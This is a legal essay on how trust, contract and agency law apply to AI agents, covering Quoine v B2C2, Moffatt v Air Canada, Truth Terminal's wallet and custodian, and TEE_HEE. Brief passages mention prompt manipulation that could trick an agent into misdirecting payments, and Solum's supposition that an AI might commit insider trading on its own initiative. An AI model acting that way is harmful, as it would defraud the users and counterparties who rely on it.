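Solum (1992), in *Legal Personhood for Artificial Intelligences*, asked whether an AI could be the trustee. He imagined the change in three stages. At first, a program invests the money, pays the beneficiaries and files the tax return, while a human trustee makes the final decisions. Later, people notice that trusts do worse when the human overrides the program, so they require the trustee to follow the program's advice, and one person signs papers for thousands of trusts. Finally, someone sets up a trust without a human trustee, to save the trustee's fee and remove the risk of embezzlement.

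American law already let companies and governments be trustees, so a trustee did not have to be human. Solum saw that this did not settle whether an AI could be one, because companies have human directors. He considered two objections to the idea.

One objection was that an AI could not answer for its mistakes. It has no savings, so a beneficiary who lost money through a bad investment would have nothing to claim. Solum replied that the AI could buy insurance, perhaps more cheaply than a human could. He admitted that insurance might not cover deliberate wrongdoing and that nobody can jail a program. But he argued that if punishment exists to deter theft, a program that cannot steal does not need deterring. He was less sure how to answer people who think punishment should also give wrongdoers what they deserve.

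The other objection was that a program may lack the judgment a trustee needs. Solum borrowed a textbook example in which a trustee is told to invest in Imperial Russian bonds, which a revolution then makes worthless. He pictured a program that kept buying them at the low prices. A trustee may also have to be fair to both a widow who needs income now and the children who will inherit what is left, or decide whether to settle a lawsuit. Solum suggested that a simple trust could avoid most of these choices and hand the rest to a human.

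Solum did not think the human in reserve was the real trustee. If the AI ran thousands of trusts for years without needing help, it would be odd to call someone who had never worked on them the trustee. But he thought the law should not accept an AI that would abandon the trust whenever someone unexpectedly sued.

The objection about judgment has weakened a great deal since 1992. A current AI model would recognise that a revolution threatened the value of the old government's bonds, and could probably suggest alternatives.

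The objection about responsibility has held up better. An insurer needs a policyholder who can make a contract and pay the premiums, so either the AI would have to become a legal person first, or a human or firm would have to buy the policy. Solum's point about theft also assumed a program built only to carry out the trust, but a stranger may be able to trick a general-purpose AI agent into sending money to the wrong account. Solum acknowledged part of this problem in a footnote, where he wrote that a sufficiently intelligent AI might commit a crime on its own initiative, for instance by trading on inside information it got from other AIs.

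*Tool or Colleague?*, an essay against AI personhood, argues that people must choose between treating AI as an instrument and treating it as a partner with a will of its own. Treating it as an instrument gives a workable rule for trusts. A human trustee who follows a program's advice is using a tool, and Solum thought this would probably not break the rule against handing the job to someone else. She is still the trustee, and she is liable if the tool fails because of her carelessness.

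### OpenClaw and the duty in a prompt

Winston Ma, who teaches at NYU School of Law, applied the comparison to OpenClaw in Bloomberg Government's *OpenClaw Raises Questions on AI Agents Acting as Trustees* (2026). OpenClaw is a free, open-source program that people connect to their email, calendars and other accounts. A user might tell it to manage an inbox for a week or negotiate with a supplier. A timer starts it at intervals to check its goals and act on them, often while the user is asleep.

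Ma compares this with a trustee's work. OpenClaw has standing authority to act without waiting for each instruction, and it uses its own judgment. It is also meant to serve one person loyally, and its actions can affect people who never agreed to deal with it. But Ma finds that it lacks what makes a trustee accountable. It holds no legal title, and nobody can sue it. Its fiduciary duty is only a system prompt, the standing instructions the software gives the AI model, which no court can enforce.

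These gaps seem more important than the similarities. Ma describes a trustee as a special kind of agent, but an English trustee has to act independently, and a beneficiary cannot normally give the trustee orders. OpenClaw's user can change its instructions or switch it off at any time, which makes it more like an assistant than a trustee.

The prompt is also a poor substitute for the rule in *Keech*. Suppose Ruth lets OpenClaw manage the grandson's shares and writes in the prompt that it must act only in his interest, but it sells his best shares to her at half price. As trustee, Ruth would have to return the shares or hand over her profit, whether or not OpenClaw had followed its prompt, and even if she didn't know about the sale when it happened.

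## Contracts made by software: Quoine v B2C2

Ruth would have to undo a cheap share sale to herself because she is a trustee, but two strangers who trade through software owe each other no such duty. If their programs trade at an absurd price while both are asleep, a court has to decide under contract law whether the deal stands. Singapore's highest court faced this question after a night of trading in the digital currencies bitcoin and ether.

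### Thirteen trades in one night

Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange in Singapore. It was also a market-maker there, constantly offering to buy and sell so that other users had someone to trade with, and it made about 98 per cent of the market-making trades. Its trading program, the Quoter, based its prices on those of other exchanges.

On 13 April 2017 Quoine changed some passwords and forgot to update the Quoter. The program could no longer read outside prices, so it stopped placing new orders to trade ether for bitcoin. It sent no error message because that setting was off. By 19 April other users' trades had used up nearly all the existing orders.

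According to the Singapore Court of Appeal's judgment in *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020), two customers, a firm called Pulsar and a man named Yu Tomita, had borrowed ether from Quoine to trade with. The exchange's software valued their positions against the few remaining orders and calculated that they might not be able to repay. It then automatically bought ether for them at the best price on offer.

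That price came from B2C2, an English trading firm. B2C2's program normally calculated its prices from the 20 best orders on the exchange. Maxime Boonen, the director who designed it, knew the program would stop working if it found too few orders, so he gave it a fallback price for selling ether. He first chose a very high number, then cut it to 50 bitcoin and finally to 10. The market price was about 0.04 bitcoin.

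In 13 trades, the two customers paid B2C2 about 3,092 bitcoin for about 309 ether, roughly 250 times the 12 or so bitcoin it would have cost at the market rate. Pulsar had only about 13.5 bitcoin in its account, but the exchange did not check whether a customer could afford a forced purchase, so it spent about 3,000 bitcoin on Pulsar's behalf.

At 6.15 the next morning, Boonen emailed Quoine about a "Major Quoine database breakdown". Quoine reversed the trades that day. B2C2 sued, pointing to the exchange's terms, which made a filled order "irreversible". Quoine had warned on its website that it might cancel trades at an "aberrant value", but the courts held that this warning was not part of the contract. Quoine therefore had to argue that the trades were invalid.

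The trial judge found for B2C2. In February 2020 the Court of Appeal agreed by four to one that Quoine had broken its contract. The trial had dealt only with liability, so the appeal judges did not set the damages.

B2C2 lost on one point: all five appeal judges rejected its argument that Quoine held B2C2's bitcoin on trust. Quoine's database recorded what it owed each customer, but its wallet might contain a different amount, so the customers were more like bank depositors. If an AI agent's coins are in an exchange account, its sponsor might likewise have only a claim against the exchange, and that claim would be worth little if the exchange went bankrupt.

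### Why the programmer's knowledge mattered

A very bad price does not by itself release a party from a contract. Under Singapore law, whether a party who made a mistake can get out of the contract depends on what the other side knew. If the other side actually knew of a mistake about a term, there is no contract. If it only ought to have known, and also behaved unconscionably, a court can set the contract aside.

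The judges used an English case from 1871 to explain what counts as a mistake about a term. A racehorse trainer agreed to buy oats, thinking they were old, and the farmer delivered new ones. The trainer still had to pay if the farmer knew only that the trainer believed the oats were old, but could refuse if the farmer knew that the trainer thought the farmer was promising old oats.

These rules assume that somebody had a state of mind when the contract was made, but no human knew about the trades on the night of 19 April. Quoine asked the court to imagine the two sides meeting on a trading floor that night. The majority, led by Chief Justice Sundaresh Menon, called this "wholly artificial". The traders had chosen to let programs deal for them and had kept no right to check the results first.

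The majority instead considered B2C2's program, which was deterministic, so the same input always produced the same output. It offered ether at 10 bitcoin because Boonen had written that number into it. Any human thinking behind the offer was therefore his, and he had done it when he wrote the program. The judges asked whether he had known, or should have known, that only a mistaken trader would accept the price, and whether he had set it to exploit such a mistake.

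They accepted the trial judge's finding that he had not. Boonen mainly wanted to keep the program running and protect his firm in freak market conditions. He thought a sale at 10 bitcoin was unlikely and had not considered in any detail how one might happen. His email showed that he recognised the breakdown the next morning, after the contracts had been made.

The majority also took into account anything a programmer or user learned before the contract was made. If Boonen had discovered on 18 April that the Quoter was broken and had left his program running to profit from it, his earlier innocence would not have protected him.

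In any case, the majority did not think the customers had made a mistake about a term. The customers had assumed that the exchange would work properly, and that assumption was more like the trainer's private belief about the oats.

One weakness of this approach is that a programmer can benefit from not thinking ahead. If Boonen had worked out that only a malfunction would lead someone to accept 10 bitcoin, B2C2 would have had a weaker case. Asking what he should have known only reduces this problem, because Quoine would also have had to prove unconscionable conduct.

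### What the dissenting judge would have done

Jonathan Mance would have let Quoine reverse the trades. He agreed that there had been no mistake about a term, so he relied on the court's more flexible power to set aside unfair bargains. He wrote that computers are "outworkers, not overlords," and would have asked whether any reasonable trader who knew the circumstances would have concluded that a fundamental error had caused the trades. Boonen had concluded this as soon as he saw them.

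His test does not require a programmer to predict a particular breakdown. It also applies when nobody is to blame, as in his example of a mouse eating through a cable. Quoine had been careless, but he did not think its carelessness justified a windfall for B2C2 of perhaps millions of dollars.

This approach makes trades less certain. Before Quoine reversed the trades, B2C2's software had already resold nearly a third of the bitcoin on nine other exchanges. Mance thought a court could refuse to undo a trade if that would harm an innocent buyer, though nobody had argued that these resales were an obstacle. An error is also easy to recognise at 250 times the market price, but much harder at twice the market price during a crash.

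The majority's result seems reasonable for professional traders, because they can choose an exchange with clear rules on cancelling trades. The majority's reasoning is harder to apply when the software itself comes up with the price.

### When nobody wrote the price

Suppose Dana tells an AI agent to sell her ether for as much as it can get. While she is asleep, the agent finds an exchange with almost no orders, works out that the exchange has broken down, and offers to sell at 10 bitcoin per ether. Another customer's automatic order accepts the offer.

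Nobody wrote a rule that produced this offer. The engineers who trained the model never thought about Dana's ether, and they are not parties to the contract. If a court looked only at what the engineers knew, the customer would almost never have a case.

Dana is a better candidate because she chose the goal and left the software running, and the majority in Singapore was willing to consider the knowledge of "the person running the algorithm" as well as the programmer's. But she was asleep and knew nothing about the breakdown. If only her knowledge counts, she can keep a profit that a court might have taken away if she had noticed the fault and made the offer herself.

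A court could instead treat Dana as knowing what the AI agent found out, just as a firm is usually treated as knowing what its sales manager learns while negotiating a deal. The AI agent's log might record that the exchange had failed, whereas Boonen's program had no information about why there were so few orders. But the rule for sales managers depends on the manager being the firm's agent in law. A model's written reasoning is also not always a reliable account of how it reached a decision, and users might stop keeping logs that could be used against them.

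The trial judge in *Quoine* expected the law to develop as such disputes arose, particularly where a computer could be said to have "a mind of its own".

Mance's test avoids this difficulty because it depends on what a reasonable trader would have made of the deal, regardless of how the software arrived at the price. Any trader would have seen that something had gone wrong with Dana's sale, so a court could set it aside. The test seems the best of these options for AI agents, although it comes from a dissent. It also covers only obvious errors, so it would not help a confused seller who agreed to a price 30 per cent below the market.

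An AI agent can also make a mistake that hurts its own user. Suppose Dana's agent lists her $2,000 bicycle for $20, and a buyer who can see the error accepts at once. If Dana had mistyped the price herself, she could probably escape the contract because the buyer knew. But she never saw the listing, so a court might say that she made no mistake about the price and only assumed that her software would work.

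### Electronic agents in American statutes

American legislators settled the easier question of whether software could form a contract at all. Section 14 of the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a model statute from 1999, lets the parties' "electronic agents" make a contract even if no human knew about it or reviewed the terms. It also covers a person who deals with a program, for example by clicking a button that she knows will complete a purchase.

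According to *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI*, a guide by the law firm Proskauer, the District of Columbia and every state except New York have adopted the act. The Massachusetts General Court's *Section 14* is that state's version of the rule.

The drafters regarded an electronic agent as a tool, and section 9 treats what it does as the act of the person using it. Despite the name, it is not an agent in law. If a shop's computer orders more paper when stocks run low, the shop has placed the order, just as if an employee had typed it. A signature made with the shop's private key is good evidence that the order came from the shop, but the shop can try to prove that a hacker used the key.

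Section 10 protects people who make mistakes when dealing with someone else's software. A customer who types 1,000 instead of 100 can cancel if the software gave her no chance to correct the error. To cancel, she must tell the seller promptly, follow reasonable instructions for returning the goods, and not have benefited from them. A seller can prevent such cancellations by adding a confirmation screen.

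This right does not cover errors by the software. If Dana's AI agent orders 1,000 light bulbs instead of 100, she has to rely on the general law of mistake, with the difficulties that arose in Singapore. The drafters were thinking of programs that followed preset instructions. They foresaw that software might one day learn and rewrite its own instructions, and left courts to adapt the definition.

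Courts can reach the same starting point without a statute. The Singapore Court of Appeal relied on a 2007 English case in which software quoted prices and issued insurance policies automatically. The policies bound the insurers even though the insurers did not yet know about them. The English judge compared the software to a ticket machine in a car park, where the owner makes an offer by leaving the machine ready to take money.

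### The 2024 model law

The United Nations Commission on International Trade Law (UNCITRAL) drafts model statutes that countries can adopt. Its Model Law on Automated Contracting, which it approved in July 2024, expressly covers software that can give different outputs for the same input. The guide published with the text (UNCITRAL, 2025) describes automated systems as tools "with no independent will or legal personality".

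Article 7 sets the rules for attributing an automated system's actions to a person. The parties can agree on a procedure for this. If they have not, the action is attributed to the person who used the system for that purpose. The guide suggests looking at who deployed the system, controlled its settings and benefited. Someone who uses an AI agent to buy shoes is therefore probably the buyer, even though a technology company runs the model. The buyer may have a separate claim against the company if the design was faulty.

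An unexpected result does not change whose act it was, but there is still the question of whose knowledge counts. The drafters considered a rule based on how the system was designed and the circumstances in which someone put it to use, but they dropped it and left the question to judges.

They did include an optional rule on surprises. Under article 8, the other party cannot rely on what the system did if two conditions are met:

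- The user could not reasonably have expected it.
- The other party knew, or should have known, that the user did not expect it.

This would probably release Dana from the $20 bicycle sale. The buyer might reply that everyone knows AI agents make strange mistakes, so she should have expected one. If a court accepted that argument, the article would have little effect, since the guide says the article is aimed mainly at unpredictable AI systems. It would make more sense to ask whether Dana could have expected a sale at anything like that price.

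It is less clear that article 8 would have changed the result in *Quoine*. The two customers could hardly have expected to pay 250 times the market price. But whether B2C2 should have known this depends on whether the court imagines a trader looking at the deal or one who has left everything to a program, and the judges in Singapore disagreed on that. The parties can also agree to exclude the article, and the exchange's "irreversible" term might have done so.

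The model law has no force in a country until that country enacts it. The UN General Assembly recommended it to all states in December 2024. By then, more than 90 states had enacted UNCITRAL's older model law on electronic commerce, and they could add the new rules to it. UNCITRAL (2026) listed the new model law alongside the older ones in a review of its e-commerce texts.

Private contracts may spread similar rules sooner, because article 7 gives priority to whatever the parties have agreed. *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions* (Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner, 2026), a working draft of terms for businesses, cites the model law. The draft is being prepared for the European Law Institute, which had not approved it when it was circulated in May 2026.

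### Why authority fits software badly

Courts could also apply the ordinary law of agency. A human agent binds her principal if he agreed that she could make the deal (actual authority), or if his words or conduct lead an outsider to reasonably believe that she may act for him (apparent authority).

Suppose Omar asks his friend Lena to buy him a fridge for up to $500, and she agrees to pay $900. She has no actual authority to spend that much. If Omar had told the shop that Lena handled all his purchases, he would still have to pay, but he could claim his loss from her. If he had not told the shop anything, he would not have to pay, and the shop could sue Lena for claiming authority she did not have.

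An AI agent cannot take Lena's place. It cannot consent to act for Omar or owe him a fiduciary duty, and neither he nor the shop can sue it for exceeding its authority. If a court applied the agency rules anyway and found no apparent authority, the shop would have nobody to claim from.

Treating the software as Omar's tool closes this gap, because the $900 order is then his own. He must pay unless the law of mistake or a rule like article 8 releases him. A child could usually cancel such a purchase, but Omar cannot cancel merely because no human reviewed it. This result is hard on a user who set a clear limit, but Omar chose the software and could have given it a payment card with a $500 cap.

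The idea of authority still helps us judge what the shop could reasonably believe. If the order arrives with a signed mandate that states the $500 limit, the shop can hardly claim it relied on a promise of $900. If Omar wrote the limit only in his private instructions to the AI agent, the shop had no way of knowing about it.

Agency law also still governs the people who use the software, and UNCITRAL's guide says that article 7 is not meant to displace it. When an office manager uses an AI agent to order chairs, article 7 may attribute the order to her, and her employer must then pay because she had authority as an employee to place it.

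### Air Canada's chatbot

A firm's software can also mislead customers into making a contract with the firm. *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims decision by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, concerns a chatbot that did this. Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, and Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved passengers. It replied that customers could apply for the discount within 90 days of the ticket being issued, even if they had already travelled. Moffatt bought two tickets at the full fare and applied within a week. Air Canada refused because its policy, stated on a page the chatbot had linked to in its reply, did not allow applications after the trip.

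Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. Tribunal member Christopher Rivers took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called it "a remarkable submission". He held that the chatbot was part of the website and that customers should not have to check one part of a website against another. He awarded C$650.88 in damages, or C$812.02 with interest and fees.

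The argument would have been weak even if a human had answered Moffatt's question, because employers are ordinarily responsible for what their staff tell customers. But the decision is a limited guide to harder cases. The legal scholar Hedley (2024), in *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, called it a low-level decision that analysed the problem rather superficially, but expected many similar disputes.

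Moffatt won because Air Canada had been careless, not because the chatbot's answer was a term of the contract. Carelessness was easy to find because the chatbot contradicted the airline's own web page. A firm might have a better defence if it had tested its chatbot thoroughly and the chatbot gave one false answer in a million. A customer who could show that the answer was a term of the contract would not need to prove carelessness, but the firm might then point to written terms that said otherwise. Air Canada tried to rely on its written terms but never gave the tribunal a copy.

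## Truth Terminal: an AI account with a fortune and a human custodian

Andy Ayrey, an artist and researcher from New Zealand, wants his chatbot, Truth Terminal, to become independent of him so that it can keep its own money. Air Canada, by contrast, wanted a tribunal to treat its chatbot as separate so that the airline would not have to pay. Truth Terminal posts on the social network X, and fans have sent it digital tokens that were worth more than $66 million on paper at their peak.

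Truth Terminal is an unusual AI agent because it can't post or make payments without a human. This makes it more like a Hindu deity than like the trading programs in *Quoine*. People give it property, and someone else looks after that property and reports what it wants.

### How strangers came to fund a chatbot

The project grew out of an experiment in March 2024, according to Solana Compass' *Truth Terminal*, a guide for users of the Solana blockchain. Ayrey left two copies of Claude 3 Opus, an AI model from Anthropic, alone to chat with each other. Over more than 9,000 conversations, they produced a joke religion based on Goatse, an obscene picture from the early internet. He then trained a version of Meta's Llama 3.1 model on the conversations and his own journal entries. Pirate Wires reports that he meant to copy himself, but a coding error filled the training data with exchanges in which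 Claude refused to go along with something he had said, and the copy turned out more like a rude teenager.

Truth Terminal's first post appeared in June 2024. A month later, the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen began a conversation with it on X. The bot's replies included requests for a processor of its own, $10,000 to $15,000 for "AI tunings" and $20,000 to $30,000 for financial security, according to IBTimes' *Permissionless Funding*. Solana Compass adds that the request included a stipend for Ayrey. Andreessen sent $50,000 in bitcoin and called it a grant with no conditions.

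Most of the fortune came from memecoins, tokens with no underlying business whose price depends on the popularity of a joke. The bot received a link to a new one, Goatseus Maximus (GOAT), on 10 October 2024, when a stranger replied to a Goatse post. Ayrey later told the BBC that he asked the model several times whether it supported the token. It answered yes each time, so he approved a post endorsing it. Unknown traders launched another token, Fartcoin, after finding the name in a list of fundraising ideas generated by the model. Ayrey says that neither he nor the bot created the tokens.

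Traders bought GOAT and sent some of it to the bot's wallet. Arkham's *Terminal Of Truths* (2024) suggested that people had also sent other memecoins to the wallet for marketing. A trader who owns most of a new token and gives a little to a famous account may profit if the account mentions it.

### Paper millions

Newspapers and crypto sites called Truth Terminal the first AI millionaire, or nearly one. In October 2024 the Daily Dot doubted that it had made its fortune "all on its own", because the money came from traders' donations and from Andreessen. The sums also depended heavily on the date.

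| Date | What was valued | Value at quoted prices | Source |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| July 2024 | Andreessen's bitcoin | $50,000 | IBTimes |
| 15 October 2024 | The Solana wallet, including 1.93 million GOAT | about $656,000 | Arkham |
| Early 2025 | All the crypto holdings, at their peak | over $66 million | Solana Compass |

By 23 January 2025, the wallet held more than 500 kinds of memecoin with a quoted value of $43 million, Vasileva reported in *Truth Terminal AI agent liquidated FARTCOIN holdings via OTC deal* (2025). A single gift of 90,000 BORI, one of those memecoins, accounted for more than $25 million of this. Vasileva added that nobody could easily sell the tokens without "essentially killing the projects".

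A quoted price is only the price of the latest trade, which may have been tiny. Suppose a famous wallet holds a million tokens quoted at $1 each, but buyers want only 50,000 at that price. The first 50,000 sell for $50,000, each later batch sells for less, and other holders who see the wallet selling will probably rush to sell too. The owner might end up with a small fraction of the million dollars. Solana Compass reports that the value of Truth Terminal's holdings has fallen far below its peak.

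Some reports also quoted GOAT's market value, the price of one token multiplied by the number in existence. In October 2024 this was just under $300 million, according to Blockworks' *An absurdist AI bot sparked a viral memecoin. Welcome to the future?*, while the bot's wallet held a little over $500,000. Other people therefore owned nearly all the wealth that the bot's posts had helped create.

### Who held the keys and chose the posts

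In October 2024, Ayrey said that he managed the wallet and would transfer it to "a legal entity (trust or similar)" designed to meet the bot's needs, according to ChainCatcher, a cryptocurrency news site. By December he shared control, at least in part. The money could move only after Ayrey and other members of a Truth Terminal council approved, according to Solana Compass, which relied on a TechCrunch report.

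Whether Ayrey could have emptied the wallet alone depends on how the council's approval works. Some wallets have several keys and release funds only after a set number of people have signed. If the council used one, he would have needed other people's signatures. He could have acted alone if he held the only key and had merely agreed to consult the others.

The model reads its feed on X and drafts replies, and Ayrey decides which ones to post, a job he compared to looking after "a very poorly behaved dog". He has connected it to a program that lets it use a computer, browse the web and talk to other AIs, but he told the BBC in October 2025 that it cannot post without him. If a draft looks harmful, he asks for more options and picks the one that best fits what the AI seems to want.

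Ayrey also owned GOAT. In the October statement he disclosed 1.25 million tokens that other people had given him, and said he had passed some on to friends and AI researchers. His 1.25 million tokens were worth roughly $410,000 on 15 October, at the price of about 33 cents implied by Arkham's valuation.

On 29 October 2024 hackers took over his personal X account and used it to advertise a fake token. Traders bought it because his name was attached, and the hackers made about $600,000 before the price collapsed. They did not get into Truth Terminal's account or wallets, but the team still moved the funds to new wallets.

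### Is there a foundation?

In January 2025 Ayrey announced a foundation for Truth Terminal. ChainCatcher's *Truth Terminal established a foundation and completed off-exchange trading of FARTCOIN* (2025) reported that the foundation would manage the wallet and the intellectual property, protect the project from outside interference and help the bot reach its current goals. It could hire staff, give grants and buy computer hardware. Ayrey called it a short-term arrangement until Truth Terminal could become autonomous.

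It was created partly for legal reasons. Pandey reports in *Truth Terminal Foundation Brings Independent AI to Crypto* that a review had found Ayrey legally responsible for the wallet, the intellectual property and the bot's general management. Vasileva writes that lawyers were also looking for a way to assign the tokens to Truth Terminal without leaving Ayrey with a huge tax bill. If a tax authority charged him 30 per cent of a gift's quoted value on the day it arrived, for example, he would owe $300,000 on a token quoted at $1 million, even if he could later sell it for only $50,000.

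It is unclear how far the plan has got. Solana Compass says Ayrey set up a non-profit called the Truth Collective in early 2025, but also reports that the BBC described it as "planned" and that the project's own roadmap still lists its "legal container" as in progress. The organisation cannot own a wallet until it exists. None of these accounts gives the foundation's country of registration, legal form or governing document. The safest reading is that Ayrey announced a foundation and began using the name while some or all of the legal work remained unfinished.

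If the foundation is a separate legal person and the assets have passed to it, someone with a claim against it can collect from the wallet. If not, the claimant probably has to pursue Ayrey, and his personal creditors may be able to reach the tokens too. Even if the foundation were fully set up, someone defamed by a post might still have a claim against Ayrey for publishing it, because he approves the posts.

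The governing document would also determine who could remove Ayrey. Donors normally lose control of a gift once it is made, and the bot cannot complain to a court. A public regulator might supervise a charity, but not every non-profit is a charity. Until a document with clear rules appears, the check on Ayrey is a council that outsiders cannot compel to do its job.

### The Fartcoin sale

The best test of these arrangements is a sale on 21 January 2025, two days before ChainCatcher reported on the foundation. An anonymous buyer privately bought 15 million Fartcoin from the wallet and agreed not to resell them in a way that would disturb the market. Truth Terminal kept about 5.1 million, valued at $7.4 million on 23 January. At that day's price of $1.45, the tokens sold would have been worth nearly $22 million, but neither ChainCatcher nor Vasileva reports what the buyer paid.

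There were sensible reasons to sell the 15 million tokens privately, since selling them on the open market would probably have crashed the price and hurt thousands of small holders. A finance committee had discussed the problem with Ayrey earlier that month. But in October he had promised not to touch the bot's tokens until "a transparent governance process" was in place, and in January he described a lasting council structure as something still to build. Outsiders would need to know the price and the buyer to judge whether the deal was fair. The committee may have known both, which is better than no check but isn't the transparency he promised.

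Part of the proceeds went on more GOAT for the wallet. If Ayrey still had his own 1.25 million GOAT, he was helping to spend the bot's money in a way that supported the price of his tokens. He may well have thought GOAT was a good choice because the token's community had made Truth Terminal famous. But under the rule in *Keech v Sandford*, even an honest trustee would ordinarily need the beneficiary's informed consent to keep such a profit, and a court would not recognise an AI model's "yes" as consent.

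### Choosing what the AI wants

The conflict also affects the posts. Solana Compass notes that a single approved post has moved markets. On 15 October 2024, a ten-cent rise in the price of GOAT would have added $193,000 to the quoted value of the bot's wallet and $125,000 to that of Ayrey's own tokens.

Ayrey recognised the problem early and set out several safeguards in his October statement. He said he had stopped trading once the hype began, because he knew too much about how the system worked to trade fairly, and that he would not sell his GOAT until he had published a roadmap and a research paper. He also said that Truth Terminal had written all its posts itself and that he had not put information into its prompts. He acknowledged that he hoped to benefit from the token eventually.

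By promising not to trade, he addressed the most obvious abuse, which would be to buy a token, approve a post praising it and then sell. But a person who keeps his tokens still gains when their price rises. And the assurance that the model wrote every post doesn't cover the choice of which posts to publish. If a model drafts nine jokes and one post praising a token, and its custodian publishes only the post about the token, the custodian has decided what the market sees. Before GOAT existed, ChainCatcher's *A few sentences made top Silicon Valley investors shell out $50,000* had described how the model generated the posts and the developer reviewed them and released some.

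Ayrey described his part in more detail to Agnew, in *Andy Ayrey on Truth Terminal, Agentic AI, and Data Commons*. He chooses among branches of the model's output and follows the ones that lead somewhere new. He said he was not sure whether "the agent" was the model, the ideas that people turned into tokens, or the bot he steers. He also said the model had persuaded him to act on its behalf.

This puts Ayrey in a similar position to the shebait in the Mullick family's dispute, who spoke for the idol's will. Truth Terminal's custodian is easier to check than a shebait, because a computer can keep every draft, including the ones he rejected. An independent person could also put the same question to the model in several neutral wordings. Ayrey reduced the risk that the model's answer about GOAT was a fluke by asking repeatedly. But he asked the questions himself, and he had trained the model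 on conversations full of Goatse jokes, so a refusal of a token named after one would have been surprising.

Even a perfectly consistent answer would not show that the model has interests. Fabian Stelzer, a cognitive scientist, told the BBC that today's models have no desires when nobody is prompting them, and compared Truth Terminal's followers to an audience that wants to suspend its disbelief. If he is right, a council that serves the bot's "needs" is serving goals that came from Ayrey's training data and that Ayrey helped to select. Ayrey could meet this objection by writing the goals down as a purpose, such as paying for the bot's computing and publishing research about it. An outsider could then compare the spending with the purpose. Under ordinary English trust law, the purpose would still need someone who could enforce it in court.

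### Whether the money is simply Ayrey's

A sceptic would say that Ayrey is an artist with a popular character, not a custodian. When people throw coins into a street puppet's hat, the coins belong to the puppeteer. Nobody will sue him for spending them on rent, even if he said the puppet was saving for a holiday. Ayrey built Truth Terminal, trained it partly on his own diary and chooses its lines. The bot cannot legally own anything. Andreessen attached no conditions to his gift, and the anonymous traders who sent tokens seem to have set none either.

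This is probably right about who owns the assets today, unless they have passed to a properly formed foundation. It is consistent with the review that found Ayrey legally responsible. His October promise to transfer the wallet to a trust or something similar does not obviously change who owns the assets, because intending to create a trust later is different from creating one now.

The puppet comparison is less useful as a guide to how Ayrey should behave. He has said publicly that the wallet exists to meet the bot's needs, and some people may have donated or bought tokens because they believed him. If he spent the money on himself, those people would have good reason to feel misled, and a few might have a legal claim, depending on what he had told them and when. None of these reports contains an accusation that he took money from the wallet.

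Ayrey prefers to compare the bot to a child. He told Agnew that many people were making money "off the output of what is basically — a baby". California's Coogan statute requires employers to put part of a child performer's pay where the parents cannot spend it, but no law required anyone to do this for Truth Terminal. Jackie Coogan also sued once he grew up, whereas if Ayrey's council fails, a human will have to bring the complaint, and it is not obvious which humans have the right to do so.

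### A key that no developer held

In 2024 the AI developer Nous Research described an experiment that tried to do without a human custodian. Its staff worked with members of Teleport/Flashbots on an AI agent called TEE_HEE, which had an X account and could send and receive the digital currency ether. They criticised Truth Terminal, arguing that Ayrey might faithfully pass on everything the model wrote but could also interfere without anyone noticing. They added that even a sincere promise to forget a password does not prove that it has been forgotten.

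They solved this by running the program inside a trusted execution environment, a sealed area of a computer chip designed to stop even the machine's owner from reading or changing what happens inside. The program created its wallet key there, so the developers never saw it. The chip also produced a signed certificate identifying the running software. Outsiders could check that the certificate matched the published code and that the code contained no instruction to hand over the key.

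If the chip and the code are sound, this is good evidence that no developer could secretly sign a payment while the system was running. For Truth Terminal, the same technique would address the fear that a custodian might empty the wallet.

It shows much less about independence. The developers wrote the program and decided what it could do. They kept the account and the AI agent's memory inside the sealed area, but the AI model ran on an outside service, which they trusted to return its answers unaltered. Anyone who tampered with those answers could have influenced the AI agent without having access to the key. Strangers could perhaps also have influenced it by writing something persuasive on X. The developers could also turn off the machine.

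Nous Research went further and wrote that "true property is defined by what one can independently defend". The sealed hardware did make TEE_HEE's coins hard to steal, but it didn't make TEE_HEE their owner, because controlling a key is not the same as owning the coins.

The same protection is a problem for anyone with a valid claim. If a court ruled that some of Truth Terminal's tokens belonged to someone else, it could order Ayrey and the council to approve a transfer, and could fine or imprison them if they refused. The developers of a sealed wallet could truthfully say they could not comply. Seizing the computer would not reveal the key, and switching it off would prevent further payments but might make the coins permanently inaccessible. If the developers were liable, the court could still make them pay from their own money, but not if nobody could find them, as with an ownerless agent.

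Developers can build in exceptions. TEE_HEE's system was set to release the account's login details to its administrator seven days after launch, so a human could recover the account. A wallet could have a similar exception for court orders. But someone would have to decide whether an order was genuine, and whoever could trigger the exception would have some of the power that the sealed hardware was meant to take away.

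Splitting the power to approve payments may be a better compromise. Suppose an independent lawyer, a person chosen by donors and Ayrey each held a key to Truth Terminal's wallet, and every payment required any two of the keys. Ayrey could not spend the money alone, and a court could order any of the three to sign. Truth Terminal's council may already work somewhat like this, but donors and claimants cannot rely on it until they know who the members are and whether money can leave the wallet without their approval.

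## ChatGPT Wallet and signed mandates: who bears the loss when a buying agent errs

Truth Terminal's money can leave its wallet only if a human approves. OpenAI brought a similar check to ordinary shopping in November 2026 with ChatGPT Wallet, which lets an AI agent buy things with a user's payment card after the user approves each purchase. The money clearly belongs to the user. The hard cases are those in which the agent has permission to spend it but buys the wrong thing.

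### How a Wallet purchase works

OpenAI calls its personal AI agents "dots". When they launched in September, CBS News' *Sam Altman unveils "dots," OpenAI's new AI personal agent* listed travel arrangements among the jobs they could do. OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* gives the example of a dot that notices a $300 price cut on a television the user bought a few weeks earlier, checks the shop's price-match policy, and starts a refund request once the user approves.

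Despite its name, ChatGPT Wallet stores card details, not the private key to any coins. A purchase goes through these steps, according to Pogorelec (2026), in *ChatGPT Wallet lets agents pay without seeing your card number*:

1. The user adds a card once.
2. When a dot has found something to buy, the user reviews the items, the total and the chosen card.
3. The user approves with a check such as Face ID or a fingerprint.
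4. The card network issues a payment token, a substitute card number with its own security code and expiry date.
5. The dot pays the shop with the token, and the charge appears on the user's real card.

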